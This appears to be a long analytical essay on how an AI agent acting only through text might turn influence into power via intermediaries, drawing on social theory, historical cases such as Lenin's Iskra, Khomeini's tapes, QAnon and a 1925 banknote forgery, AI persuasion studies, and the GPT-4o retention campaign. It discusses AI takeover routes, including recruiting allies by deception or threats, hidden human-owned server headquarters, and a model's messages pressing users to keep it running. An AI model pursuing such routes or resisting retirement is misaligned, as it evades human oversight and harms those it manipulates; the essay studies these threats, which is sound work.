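# The intermediaries an agent without a body needs to turn influence into power

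## Influence, power and the question of an AI without a body

A disembodied agent is a person or AI system that affects the world only by sending messages, mostly text. Examples include an exile who runs a movement by letter and a language model that reads and writes over an internet connection, since a command typed to a computer is also a message. Some researchers fear that AI systems of this kind could gain power over people without ever having bodies. Whether they could depends largely on intermediaries, which are the people, organisations and services that do for the agent what messages alone cannot do. A bank that holds the agent's money, a driver who carries its parcel and a minister who signs the order it wants are all intermediaries.

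Sceptics ask what a program that only produces text could do to people. The best-known version of the question comes from the web developer Maciej Cegłowski's talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking was brilliant but could not have talked a cat into a carrier. Boing Boing retold the example in June 2026 in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* A reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, separates two claims in the example. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017)
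 says that Hawking's intelligence did not make him especially good at predicting a cat, and that his physical limits left him little means of controlling one. A superhuman AI might be in the same position with people.

The reply was that "an internet connection is enough". An agent can trade stocks, open an email account, write to subordinates, hire freelancers, telephone someone or rent computers in the cloud without a body. To get a cat into a carrier, an AI system could hire a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. Unlike cats, people act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so an AI system can use text to persuade, hire or blackmail them.

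That answers the point about cats but leaves much open. Hawking could have asked an assistant to put the cat in its carrier and had it done within minutes, because he had a salary, a university post and people whose job was to help him. A program that hires a stranger needs the website to give it an account, the payment to go through, and the worker to turn up and do the job unsupervised.

### Two words that are easy to run together

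Influence is changing what others believe, want or choose by communicating with them. Power is the ability to get things done reliably, including against resistance and without having to persuade people each time. A writer has influenced a reader who finds an essay convincing and sends fifty dollars in response. If a treasurer pays whenever the writer requests money by letter, whatever the treasurer thinks of the purpose, the writer has some power.

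The second definition comes mainly from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will "despite resistance", on whatever basis. He found this too broad to be very useful, since almost any personal quality or set of circumstances could put someone in that position. So he added a narrower concept, *Herrschaft* (translated as "imperative control"), which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. For Weber, people obey when they act on a command because it is a command, regardless of what they think of its merits. People persuaded by an argument instead act on their own judgment of the merits, and may stop if that judgment changes.

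Weber held that skill in discussion, like skill in sport or erotic attractiveness, gives a person influence but not authority. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel likewise has no authority over them. It would have some if its managers could issue orders that the other banks obeyed whatever the content, and if someone supervised the results. He conceded that there is no sharp boundary between influence and authority in real cases.

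Weber also thought that ruling takes helpers. The head of a household can command alone, but a Bedouin chief needs followers to force passing caravans to pay him, and controlling a considerable number of people normally requires a staff. Custom, affection, material interest or ideals may bind that staff to its chief. Weber expected the arrangement to be relatively unstable if material interest was the only bond, and he thought even all these motives together were too weak without a belief that the chief had a right to command. If he was right, an agent whose only hold on its helpers is that it pays them would have relatively unstable control over them.

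Weber's account of where that belief comes from is less discouraging. Traditional authority rests on long-standing custom, so it is of little use to a newcomer. Legal authority attaches to an office, and people obey the office-holder's orders because they are formally valid. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an exceptional person and depends only on how the followers regard that person. Neither of these last two definitions requires the person giving the orders to be physically present. But Weber expected charisma to fade if the leader went a long time without success, above all if the followers got no benefit.

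The American sociologist Talcott Parsons drew the line between influence and power differently in two 1963 papers. In *The Concept of Influence*, Parsons (1963) treated influence as a medium comparable to money. People with influence can convince others without supplying the facts, because listeners trust the source. Solidarity backs influence as metal once backed currency, since people most readily take the word of someone who is "one of us". Influence can also grow the way bank credit does, when members of voluntary associations lend their names and reputations to a cause. In the companion paper, Parsons treated political power as a separate medium, similar to money in its logic but very different in substance. In a later essay, he described power as something that circulates and helps officeholders carry out their responsibilities.

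The scheme's four media were influence, power, money and commitments to shared values. The sociologist John Scott, who has worked on typologies of power, calls the scheme "incomplete and inconsistent" but still tries to build on it (Scott 2020). Two of its ideas matter for an AI system. If influence and power are different currencies, having a great deal of influence does not give anyone power unless somebody is willing to exchange one for the other. And if trust depends on being "one of us", a machine has to conceal what it is, win acceptance as something new, or rely on the reputation of a person whom others already trust.

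Other scholars objected that Parsons had made power sound too much like a possession. Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, held that power rests on command of force and exists before any law acknowledges it. The political scientist David Baldwin raised the objection most relevant to AI in *Money and Power* (1971), where he argued that money is only a resource, while purchasing power is a relation between buyer and seller. Robinson Crusoe had no purchasing power until Friday arrived, however many coins he might have saved from the wreck. Money is not always necessary, since an honest face, a reputation for honesty or an acquaintance with the seller can sometimes do nearly as well. It is not always sufficient either, since some things are not for sale and a French vending machine won't accept an American quarter.

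Baldwin's version is more useful here. An AI system that controls a million dollars in a digital wallet has a resource, but how much power that gives it depends on which landlords, hosting companies and workers will deal with it. An unknown agent without a body also lacks most of the substitutes Baldwin lists.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems could make up for their lack of bodies with numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he considered only whether AI systems would win if they turned on people, not why they would do so. He assumed only a system that could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, whereas earlier writers had relied on superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human's.

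The numbers come from a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Training takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, while one copy needs about 10^14 operations a second, or 3.2 × 10^21 a year. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky put this at over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and grow in number to billions.

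The estimate depends on the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation needed to run a copy. If training took a hundredth as much computation and the amount needed to run a copy were unchanged, the first population would be about three million. That is still a very large workforce, but no longer comparable to the world's population.

Karnofsky answered the objection that these AIs would have no bodies by comparing them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, he thought, so they should find a large set of disembodied AIs alarming too. He added that AIs could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. Allies, won by deception, threats or sincere promises of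 good treatment later, could rent property and servers for a headquarters that was safe from shutdown. Because the headquarters would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. The AIs might also use threats to recruit political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs.

Karnofsky called this part of the essay "necessarily speculative" and did not want the argument to depend on any one route. He also thought people would probably do much to give AIs power themselves, by building them into companies, and perhaps into vehicles, drones and weapons, because it was profitable. An AI that operates drones does not need to turn influence into power, because its owners have already given it that power. The harder case is an AI that can only send messages, where the argument depends entirely on the AI's allies.

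### The steps between persuading and controlling

The objection to these arguments is that they move too quickly from persuading people to controlling things. MIRI correctly lists emailing subordinates among the things that need no body, but the sender must first have subordinates. The algorithmic traders in the same passage work through accounts that firms hold in their own names. In Karnofsky's example, an ally rents the servers and can then keep the money, shut the servers down or go to the police. The people on the other planet would have the same problem. They could write brilliant letters to every bank on Earth, but the danger they posed would depend a good deal on how the banks responded.

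None of this proves that the conversion is impossible. It does mean that each part of it needs separate study, because a message falls short in a different way at each one:

- Followers: a message can win a reader's agreement, but it cannot make readers meet, divide up the work or carry on once the messages stop.
- Money: a message can ask for a payment, but it cannot hold the money or oblige a seller to take it.
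- Legal identity: no message can own a building, sign a lease in its own right or answer for a broken contract in court.
- Hands: someone with a body has to carry the parcel or plug in the server, even if the agent can hire that person online.
- Obedience: an order can reach a delegate, the person who is to carry out the agent's instructions, but sending it does not ensure that the delegate complies.
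- Threats: a message can announce harm but cannot inflict it.
- Office: only the person who holds a post, who may be a proxy for someone else, can cast its vote or sign its decrees.
- Force: a message cannot arrest anyone, or keep a building from people who want it back.

An agent does not have to take all of these steps or follow this order. For example, an agent that frightened a single official into cooperating might never need followers.

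How much the gaps matter depends partly on how many times the agent can try. If a plan needs five intermediaries in turn, and each has an even chance of cooperating, it succeeds about once in 32 tries. But an agent with many copies can make many attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − (31/32)^100, or about 96%. This is the best reason to take Karnofsky's numbers seriously even if each plan seems unlikely to succeed.

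The argument's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. A bank that catches one attempt can warn other banks. Copies of one system also resemble each other, so a check that stops one may stop the rest. If a bank opens accounts only for people who appear in person with a passport, it will reject every application from copies that can't do so, however many they send. Repeated attempts help most when intermediaries differ from one another and don't share information.

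### Chokepoints

Karnofsky's case is stronger because he describes a variety of routes to power, and blocking one leaves the others open. It is somewhat weaker if those routes depend on the same few intermediaries. A chokepoint is an intermediary that many routes to power must pass through, that has few substitutes, and that someone can observe or block. An intermediary can meet two of these conditions but not the third.

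The first test is whether routes to power depend on the intermediary. A notary who certifies property sales in a small country is easy to observe and hard to replace there, but most routes to power involve no such sale, so watching the notary would catch very little. The second test is whether the agent can switch to a substitute. Nearly every disembodied agent needs some service to carry its messages, and each email company can see its own accounts and close them. But an agent that loses one account can open another elsewhere, so no single email company is a chokepoint.

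The third test, observability, is the easiest to take for granted. Every route in the list above needs at least one person to decide to help, and nothing replaces that decision, but it happens in private and usually looks like ordinary life. The headquarters that Karnofsky imagines is hard to detect for the same reason, since a building leased by a human looks like any other leased building. A record of the lease helps only if someone can tell from it, or from what surrounds it, that this lease differs from the rest.

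These tests apply to a type of intermediary in a particular place and time. A bank account may pass all three where sellers take only bank transfers but fail the second where they also take cash or cryptocurrency.

### Learning from people who worked at a distance

AI systems have only a short record of acting through other people, so much of the evidence about intermediaries must come from humans. The most useful cases are exiles, fugitives, prisoners and others who for months or years could reach their helpers only by letter, tape, telephone or post. Leaders who met their lieutenants every week are poor guides because nobody can separate the effects of their letters from those of their meetings. Cases are also more useful when court files, letters or memoirs can show which helpers held the money, who carried the orders and what happened when somebody refused.

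Choosing cases this way introduces a bias that care can't remove. People remember the exile who came home to govern but forget the many whose letters went unanswered. The successes can therefore show that a route exists and what it required, but not how often it works. Criminal cases are biased toward failures, because trial records preserve the schemes that police uncovered and contain little about those that nobody noticed.

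Most of these leaders also began with advantages that an AI system would lack. They had bodies, and many had earned a reputation in person before they could no longer appear. Their followers already counted them as "one of us", in Parsons's phrase, and could hope to see them again. The law recognised them as persons, so even a prisoner might own a house or have a relative run a business on the family's behalf. The human record therefore probably makes turning influence into power look easier than it would be for an AI system that started as a stranger.

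In one respect, though, the record of human leaders understates what an AI could do, because none of them could make copies of themselves. A person writing from a cell or a safe house doesn't have time to answer every letter, and relies on lieutenants partly for that reason. A system running as thousands of copies could write to each recruit individually and question each delegate every day. This should help most where human leaders ran short of attention, and much less where the outcome depends on an outsider's consent, as when a bank decides whether to open an account.

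## From readers to an organisation

Most people who agree with something they have read do nothing about it. A reader in one town doesn't know who else has read the same page, has no job to do next week and can lose interest without anyone noticing. For an absent author to get such readers to act together, several things have to happen, roughly in this order. Copies have to arrive regularly, so that readers expect the next one. Someone in each place has to gather the readers and learn who they are. That organiser has to give them regular work, which keeps them in touch and shows who is reliable. Members have to pay regular dues, which cover the costs and show who is serious. Finally, members have to accept discipline, which means carrying out decisions they dislike and losing something, if only their membership, when they refuse.

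The author can ask for all of this from abroad, but people who are there have to do it. They can do it badly, stop, or take over the organisation.

### Lenin's newspaper

In December 1900 Vladimir Lenin and five other Russian Marxists brought out the first issue of *Iskra* ("The Spark") in Leipzig. They later edited it from Munich, London and Geneva. They printed about 8,000 copies per issue, and the Tsar's police could arrest readers for having one.

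Lenin built on groups that already existed. Marxists had been holding study circles in Russian cities for years, and in 1895 he and Julius Martov, later a fellow editor, helped to join about twenty circles in St Petersburg into a single League of Struggle. Nine delegates founded the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party at Minsk in 1898, but the police soon arrested most of its leaders. This left committees in many towns that shared a party name but had little contact with one another. Lenin visited several of these groups in 1900 before he went abroad, so some of the people he later wrote to had already met him.

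Lenin planned to connect the committees through the work of producing a newspaper. In a 1901 article, he wrote that a newspaper spreads ideas and stirs people up but is "also a collective organiser", an argument he expanded in the pamphlet *What Is to Be Done?* (1902). The argument focuses more on the labour behind the paper than on its contents. Someone in each town has to collect reports of strikes and arrests, send them abroad, receive the bundles and hand them out. This work recurs with every issue, even when little is happening. The people who do it learn to keep secrets and judge one another, and they form a network that can take on other tasks, even preparing an uprising. Lenin compared the paper to the line that bricklayers stretch along a wall so that masons working far apart can lay bricks that fit together.

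L. Nadezhdin, a rival revolutionary writer, thought Lenin had this backwards. He argued that even an excellent national newspaper would achieve nothing without strong local organisations. Lenin replied that local groups stayed weak because they shared no work with anyone outside their own town.

Getting the paper into Russia was slow and expensive. Travellers carried copies in suitcases with false bottoms. Paid smugglers took bundles across the Prussian border, and other loads went through Stockholm and Finland, by ship to Black Sea ports, or through Persia to Baku. Nadezhda Krupskaya, Lenin's wife and the paper's secretary, later recalled that only a small part of what they sent arrived. Supporters made up some of the loss by reprinting issues on secret presses in Kishinev and Baku.

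The paper's agents, a few dozen at most, were full-time revolutionaries who lived under false names on small allowances. Much of the money came from wealthy sympathisers such as the textile manufacturer Savva Morozov. The agents received the bundles, found safe addresses, sent back news and pressed local committees to declare their support for *Iskra*. Krupskaya wrote to them in code and invisible ink. The police opened some of these letters and arrested many agents early in 1902, but others carried on. Ten *Iskra* supporters escaped from a Kiev prison that August.

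*Iskra*'s supporters had 33 of the 51 votes at the party's second congress, held in Brussels and London in the summer of 1903, but they split before it ended. Lenin and Martov disagreed about who should count as a party member, and then about Lenin's plan to cut the editorial board from six people to three. Georgi Plekhanov, the senior editor, sided with Lenin at first but soon wanted the old editors back, and Lenin resigned that autumn. His opponents now ran the newspaper he had used to build the network, and it took him about a year to start another.

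So the case supports a narrower claim than Lenin's theory. A few exiles took over a scattered movement in under three years, mostly by letter, and the routine of distributing the paper probably helped hold it together. But Nadezhdin was right that they needed local groups to exist first. Lenin also had less control over the network than it seemed, since a quarrel among six editors was enough for him to lose the paper.

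### Khomeini's tapes

The Shah's government expelled the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini from Iran in November 1964. He spent most of the next 14 years in Najaf, a shrine city in Iraq. By the time he came home in February 1979, strikes and marches had already driven the Shah out. Few leaders have done as much from a distance, but Khomeini had far more to build on than Lenin did.

Khomeini had money, supporters and meeting places that a newcomer with a tape recorder would have lacked. He was a *marja*, a senior jurist whose rulings ordinary Shia Muslims choose to follow, and believers who chose him owed him religious dues. The main one, *khums*, is a fifth of a household's surplus income, and about half of it goes to the jurist or his representatives. Khomeini had also taught hundreds of students at the seminaries in Qom, many of whom now preached around the country. Merchants from the bazaars, the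 old market districts, had joined several religious associations into a group that supported him in 1963. Iran also had thousands of mosques where people already met.

Khomeini's representatives in Iran went on collecting dues while he was in exile. They spent part of the money on stipends for seminary students, which helped him keep the loyalty of future preachers. The police arrested some of the collectors, but donors considered payment a religious duty, so nobody had to persuade them again each year. In that respect, Khomeini already had a modest form of power in the 1960s.

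Pilgrims brought recordings of Khomeini's sermons back from Najaf, and shopkeepers and mosque-goers copied them on ordinary cassette recorders. In the poor settlements around Iran's big cities, many people listened to recorded sermons together in neighbourhood associations that they had set up themselves. Iraq expelled Khomeini in October 1978 under pressure from the Shah. The expulsion helped him, because he moved to Neauphle-le-Château, a village near Paris with better telephone lines and far more journalists. His aides read or played his statements over the telephone to supporters in Tehran, who recorded them and passed on copies.

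Religious custom supplied the regular tasks. Shia Muslims hold a ceremony on the fortieth day after a death. Police killed protesters in Qom in January 1978. Forty days later mourners marched in Tabriz, where more people died, and forty days after that mourners marched in other cities. Preachers announced the gatherings. Merchants closed the bazaars and later gave money to strikers. Khomeini encouraged all this, but he didn't have to set the schedule or explain it.

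The sociologist Charles Kurzman found that many clerics wanted to stay out of the revolution, and that Khomeini's supporters had to win them over or push them aside to use the mosques. The mosque network was valuable to Khomeini only because he had supporters in each town who could do this.

The best evidence that Khomeini had power as well as influence comes from the end of 1978. Striking oil workers had cut production so far that Iranians were running short of fuel in winter. Khomeini wrote from France to appoint a committee under Mehdi Bazargan, an engineer and opposition politician, to get enough oil flowing for use at home. Many of the strikers agreed to produce it, partly reversing a strike they believed in because he wanted them to. The committee still had to travel to the oilfields and negotiate, because Khomeini's letter was not enough by itself.

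Khomeini was also in Tehran in person for the final stage. He flew there on 1 February 1979, and over the next ten days air force technicians mutinied and crowds and guerrillas seized weapons. On 11 February the army's commanders declared the army neutral, and the Shah's last government fell. The tapes had helped to put the commanders in that position, but the commanders could still have fought, just as the princes who protected Martin Luther could have handed him over no matter how many people read his pamphlets.

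### Q, who had readers but no members

On 28 October 2017 someone began posting on 4chan, an anonymous message board, claiming to have access to secret government information. The writer, who soon signed as "Q", hinted that Donald Trump was about to arrest a ring of child abusers at the top of American public life. None of it was true. Q wrote nearly 5,000 posts over the next three years, most of them short and cryptic. By 2021, surveys suggested that millions of Americans believed at least some of the theory, which became known as QAnon.

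Most of those people never visited the board. In the first weeks, two of 4chan's volunteer moderators and a little-known YouTube broadcaster explained the posts in videos and started a forum on Reddit, a much bigger and more ordinary site. Other promoters built websites that collected the posts. Some sold merchandise or took donations. Q had not appointed these promoters and couldn't dismiss them, yet for most readers they decided what the posts meant.

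Q depended even more on the owners of one website. Within weeks Q had moved to 8chan, another anonymous board. Readers there could recognise a genuine post only by a code that the site's software calculated from Q's password and a secret held on the server. Q therefore could not reliably prove authorship of posts on any other site. In August 2019 internet companies stopped serving 8chan because several mass shooters had posted there. Q fell silent for about three months, until the owner, Jim Watkins, brought the site back as 8kun. Watkins and his son Ron, the administrator, could have cut Q off at any time or posted under Q's code. Two teams of language analysts concluded in 2022 that Ron Watkins had probably written many of the later posts, which he denied.

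Followers did small things when Q asked. In June 2020 Q invited them to take an oath, and many filmed themselves reciting it. But Q had no membership list, dues or local officers, so Q could not give one person a job, check the result or expel someone who refused. Followers who held street rallies that summer chose the dates and slogans themselves. Some of those who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 were believers, although Q had posted nothing for four weeks and had never told them to go.

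An AI system that could only post text could plausibly achieve as much as Q did. It might do a lot of harm, but it couldn't count on anyone to rent it a server.

### How much AI persuasion turns into action

The evidence on AI is strongest for the early part of the process, when an author has to win readers over. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People who talked to the leading models of the time agreed with the model's side by roughly 9 to 12 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who had no persuasive conversation. After a month, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

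A conversation with an AI model moved people 41 to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model did. Telling the model about the person so that it could tailor its arguments added less than one point. If many copies of an AI system wrote to recruits one by one, most of the benefit would probably come from answering what people said rather than from knowing who they were.

The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, but the most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. That may be good enough for a single conversation, but an organiser who has to face the same members every month has more to lose from a false claim.

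Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that chatbots often moved the preferences of opposition voters by 10 points or more. These results are for stated preferences and intentions rather than actual votes. Cost is no great obstacle. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but adds that campaigns can still expand the traditional methods more easily.

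Signing a petition is closer to what an organiser needs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and pressed the button. Talking with an AI system for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

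The versions of the AI that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, though with so few conditions they could have missed a moderate one. But the fact-heavy approach, which was among the best at changing opinions, produced the fewest signatures. Opinions also shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

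Lenin and Khomeini likewise relied on people who were already on their side. If this pattern holds for harder tasks, an AI system could change many opinions and still find few people willing to act. It would do much better by taking up a cause that already had supporters.

Money is harder to get than a signature, but AI is also good at raising it at first. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company that had worked for Save the Children for seven years. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. They gave about 21p more than a control group after talking to the AI, and about 7p more after talking to a canvasser. When they could give again about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable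 effect. An organisation funded by dues needs the same people to pay repeatedly, and the study found no evidence that one conversation has a lasting effect on giving.

The AI's advantage over people seems to come from speed and volume. In an earlier part of the same project, champion debaters who had practised against the AI did as well as a version of it that replied at human speed in messages of about 50 words. An agent limited to short, slow messages might therefore persuade no better than a talented person, though it could still write to far more people at once.

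All these experiments paid people to take part, which avoids the problem of getting anyone to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied that problem directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. It argued its case in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument. Another group used a normal chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. That conversation shifted opinion about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hints. It changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 21 percentage points, compared with about one point for the hints.

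Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The covert instruction was deliberately mild. A stronger one might have had more effect, but it would also have been easier to spot. So to gain followers, an AI system probably has to argue openly, and it must first find people willing to talk.

As a rough calculation, suppose an AI system writes to a million strangers and one in a thousand holds a real conversation with it. If the larger petition effect carried over to those thousand people, the system would gain about 200 signatures it wouldn't otherwise have had. That is enough people to start an organisation, but none of these experiments tested whether the signers would recruit a neighbour, turn up every week or follow an instruction they disliked.

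### People who acted for AI personas

In 2025 some people began voluntarily doing things for chatbots. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, searched hundreds of Reddit accounts and found a pattern that took off around April. Users, most of them talking to GPT-4o, reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct persona. They posted its messages for it, shared prompts for producing similar personas, set up forums and websites, and published appeals for AI rights. The personas shared a fascination with spirals, and people came to call the loose set of beliefs Spiralism.

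Lopez returned to the subject in March 2026 in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* and estimated that about 30% of cases led to some kind of project. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* gives an uncertain estimate of 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. Both figures depend on people who posted in public. Counting users who had a similar experience but kept it private would probably lower the 30% and raise the 10,000.

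One exchange that Lopez decoded looks like a plan for an organisation. Two personas had been writing to each other in an encoding that the users who copied their messages back and forth probably couldn't read. The text set out how often to post on various sites, named several roles for recruits and gave each newcomer a first task. But Lopez does not report that anyone took up the roles, and a language model can easily write such a plan.

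These followings also depended heavily on one product. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, and about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals afterwards. Khomeini's supporters could replay a tape if he was silent for a month, but someone attached to a conversation has nothing comparable. Some users, however, managed to recreate their personas on other companies' models.

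The withdrawal also set off a campaign under the hashtag #Keep4o, which led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to adapt and preferred the model's conversational style. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts wrote on X under the hashtag over nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes.

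GPT-4o helped write messages for the campaign to bring it back. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained on X of receiving pleas that the model had clearly written. Lopez first attributed the model's devoted fans to luck, and later became less sure. Luck still seems the better explanation, because people who write everything with a chatbot will write their protests with it too, and the campaigners had strong reasons of their own. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found many users arguing that the replacement models did not do what GPT-4o had done for them. Lopez also argues that later models can learn from accounts of this episode that the tactic worked, which holds whatever GPT-4o was trying to do.

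The model gained about six more months in ChatGPT, but no money, computers or say over how OpenAI ran it. During those months, Wu recounts, OpenAI's software could switch users who had chosen GPT-4o to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. OpenAI then announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

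The campaigners were better organised the second time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they were planning demonstrations at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and elsewhere on set dates in February. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement anyway. The followers' main leverage over the company was that some of them paid for the product, and by 2026 OpenAI evidently thought it could risk losing that revenue. An AI system would have less leverage if its followers were not its owner's customers.

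Some supporters now want a copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI can't switch off. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) described people making their own imitations. The online petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) called on OpenAI to release the model openly. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported that a long-standing campaigner had made a new proposal, asking only for the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). Developers will lose their remaining access to GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

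If OpenAI released the weights, GPT-4o could run without the company's permission, but its supporters would have to find computers for it and pay for them every month.

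## Money: raising it by message and making it spendable

Running a model on rented computers costs money every month, as do most of an organisation's other activities. An agent that can only send messages has to get someone to pay, and then somebody has to hold the payment in a form that landlords, hosting companies and workers will accept. People have raised money by letter for centuries. Holding it in a spendable form depends on banks and similar institutions, which usually want to know who their customers are.

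### The Portuguese banknote case

In 1925 Artur Alves dos Reis put about £1 million of unauthorised banknotes into circulation in Portugal. They came from the same London printers and plates as the country's real notes, and he got them with forged letters.

Alves dos Reis had already used a forged degree, from an Oxford engineering school that never existed, to join the colonial service in Angola in 1916. In 1924, while in jail in Oporto for embezzlement and illegal arms dealing, he studied the Bank of Portugal, a private company with the sole right to issue the country's notes. *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004) describes the weaknesses he found. The law limited the bank's notes to twice its capital, but the bank had issued more than a hundred times its capital, and no department checked for duplicate note numbers. He thought the country could absorb another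 300 million escudos, about £3 million, without anyone noticing. Spink Insider's *The Portuguese Banknote Case* adds that only the bank could sue counterfeiters and that anyone could buy its shares. Someone who bought control of the bank could therefore stop it from suing him.

Three men helped Alves dos Reis, though none of them knew the whole plan. José Bandeira's brother António was Portugal's minister in The Hague. Karel Marang was a Dutch businessman, and Adolf Hennies was a German whom Wigan describes as a spy. In December 1924 Marang visited Sir William Waterlow, the chairman of Waterlow and Sons, which already printed notes for the Bank of Portugal. Marang said his group was arranging a loan to rescue Angola's finances and needed notes for it. He brought a letter of introduction from a Dutch firm, and the group supplied contracts that Alves dos Reis had forged, one on official stamped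 paper. The order supposedly had to stay secret, with all correspondence going through the group, because the bank's directors were so divided over the loan.

Sir William sought written permission from the bank's governor, but he gave the request to Marang. Marang passed it to Alves dos Reis, who forged the governor's reply. The printers had relied on the people they were checking to carry both the request and the reply. When the bank later sued Waterlow and Sons, its lawyer said the plot was "so full of leaks and holes" that its success was amazing, according to a 1930 press report, *Ex-Lord Mayor of London Sued by Bank of Portugal*.

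Alves dos Reis still had to get the notes into Portugal and spend them. Marang brought them in under diplomatic privilege, as a consul of Liberia with a pass from António Bandeira. The Venezuelan minister to Portugal carried a later load of 150,000 notes for a bribe. In Oporto, freelance currency dealers used the notes to buy foreign money. Other helpers paid them into suburban bank branches and withdrew different notes from the same banks' head offices. One suspicious manager sent a note to the Bank of Portugal, which replied that it was perfectly good.

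In June 1925 Alves dos Reis opened his own bank, the Bank of Angola and Metropole, to dispose of the notes faster. Over the summer he also bought shares in the Bank of Portugal. He needed 45,000 voting shares to control it and had about 10,000 by early November.

Alves dos Reis was caught because his new bank attracted suspicion. On 23 November the Lisbon newspaper *O Século* began asking how the bank could make enormous loans without taking deposits. The reporters wrongly suspected a German plot to take over Portugal's colonies, but the attention led a counterfeiting expert, Luís Alberto Campos e Sá, to investigate. The notes looked genuine, but he found some with duplicate serial numbers. The newspaper revealed the fraud on 5 December. By then the group had spent about 200,000 notes with a total face value of 100 million escudos, or 0.88% of Portugal's annual output. Alves dos Reis received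 a 20-year sentence in 1930, and in 1932 the House of Lords ordered the printers to pay the Bank of Portugal £610,392.

Forged letters got a reputable firm to print a fortune for a man just out of prison, which is more than most people would expect letters to do. But a well-dressed visitor delivered the letters, diplomats carried the banknotes, and dealers and bank customers exchanged the notes in person. The scheme failed at the second step, making the money spendable. Nobody at Waterlow and Sons spotted the forged letters in a year of business, but the Bank of Angola and Metropole attracted hostile reporters within six months, because a bank that lends without deposits looks odd even to people who know nothing about the notes.

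### Email fraud against companies

Criminals now use a similar method against thousands of companies a year. In business email compromise, someone poses as a supplier, a manager or a lawyer, often from a hacked mailbox, and asks an employee to send a payment to a new bank account. The employee usually has a real bill to pay, just as Waterlow and Sons had a real customer in the Bank of Portugal. Companies can defend themselves by doing what Sir William did not, checking the request through a separate channel, such as a call to a number already on file.

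The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from this fraud at $3.05 billion in 2025, up from $2.77 billion the year before. The 2025 losses were reported in 24,768 complaints, an average of about $123,000 per complaint.

AI accounted for little of this, as far as anyone can tell. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that business email fraud involving AI-written text or cloned voices caused just over $30 million in losses, about 1% of the total, by the FBI's count. The true figure is probably higher, because victims often can't tell that a machine wrote the message. But criminals were already taking billions this way before language models could write a convincing email. A request to update a supplier's bank details is only a few lines long, and writing it was never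 the hard part. The criminals also need a bank account to receive the money.

### Truth Terminal's gifts

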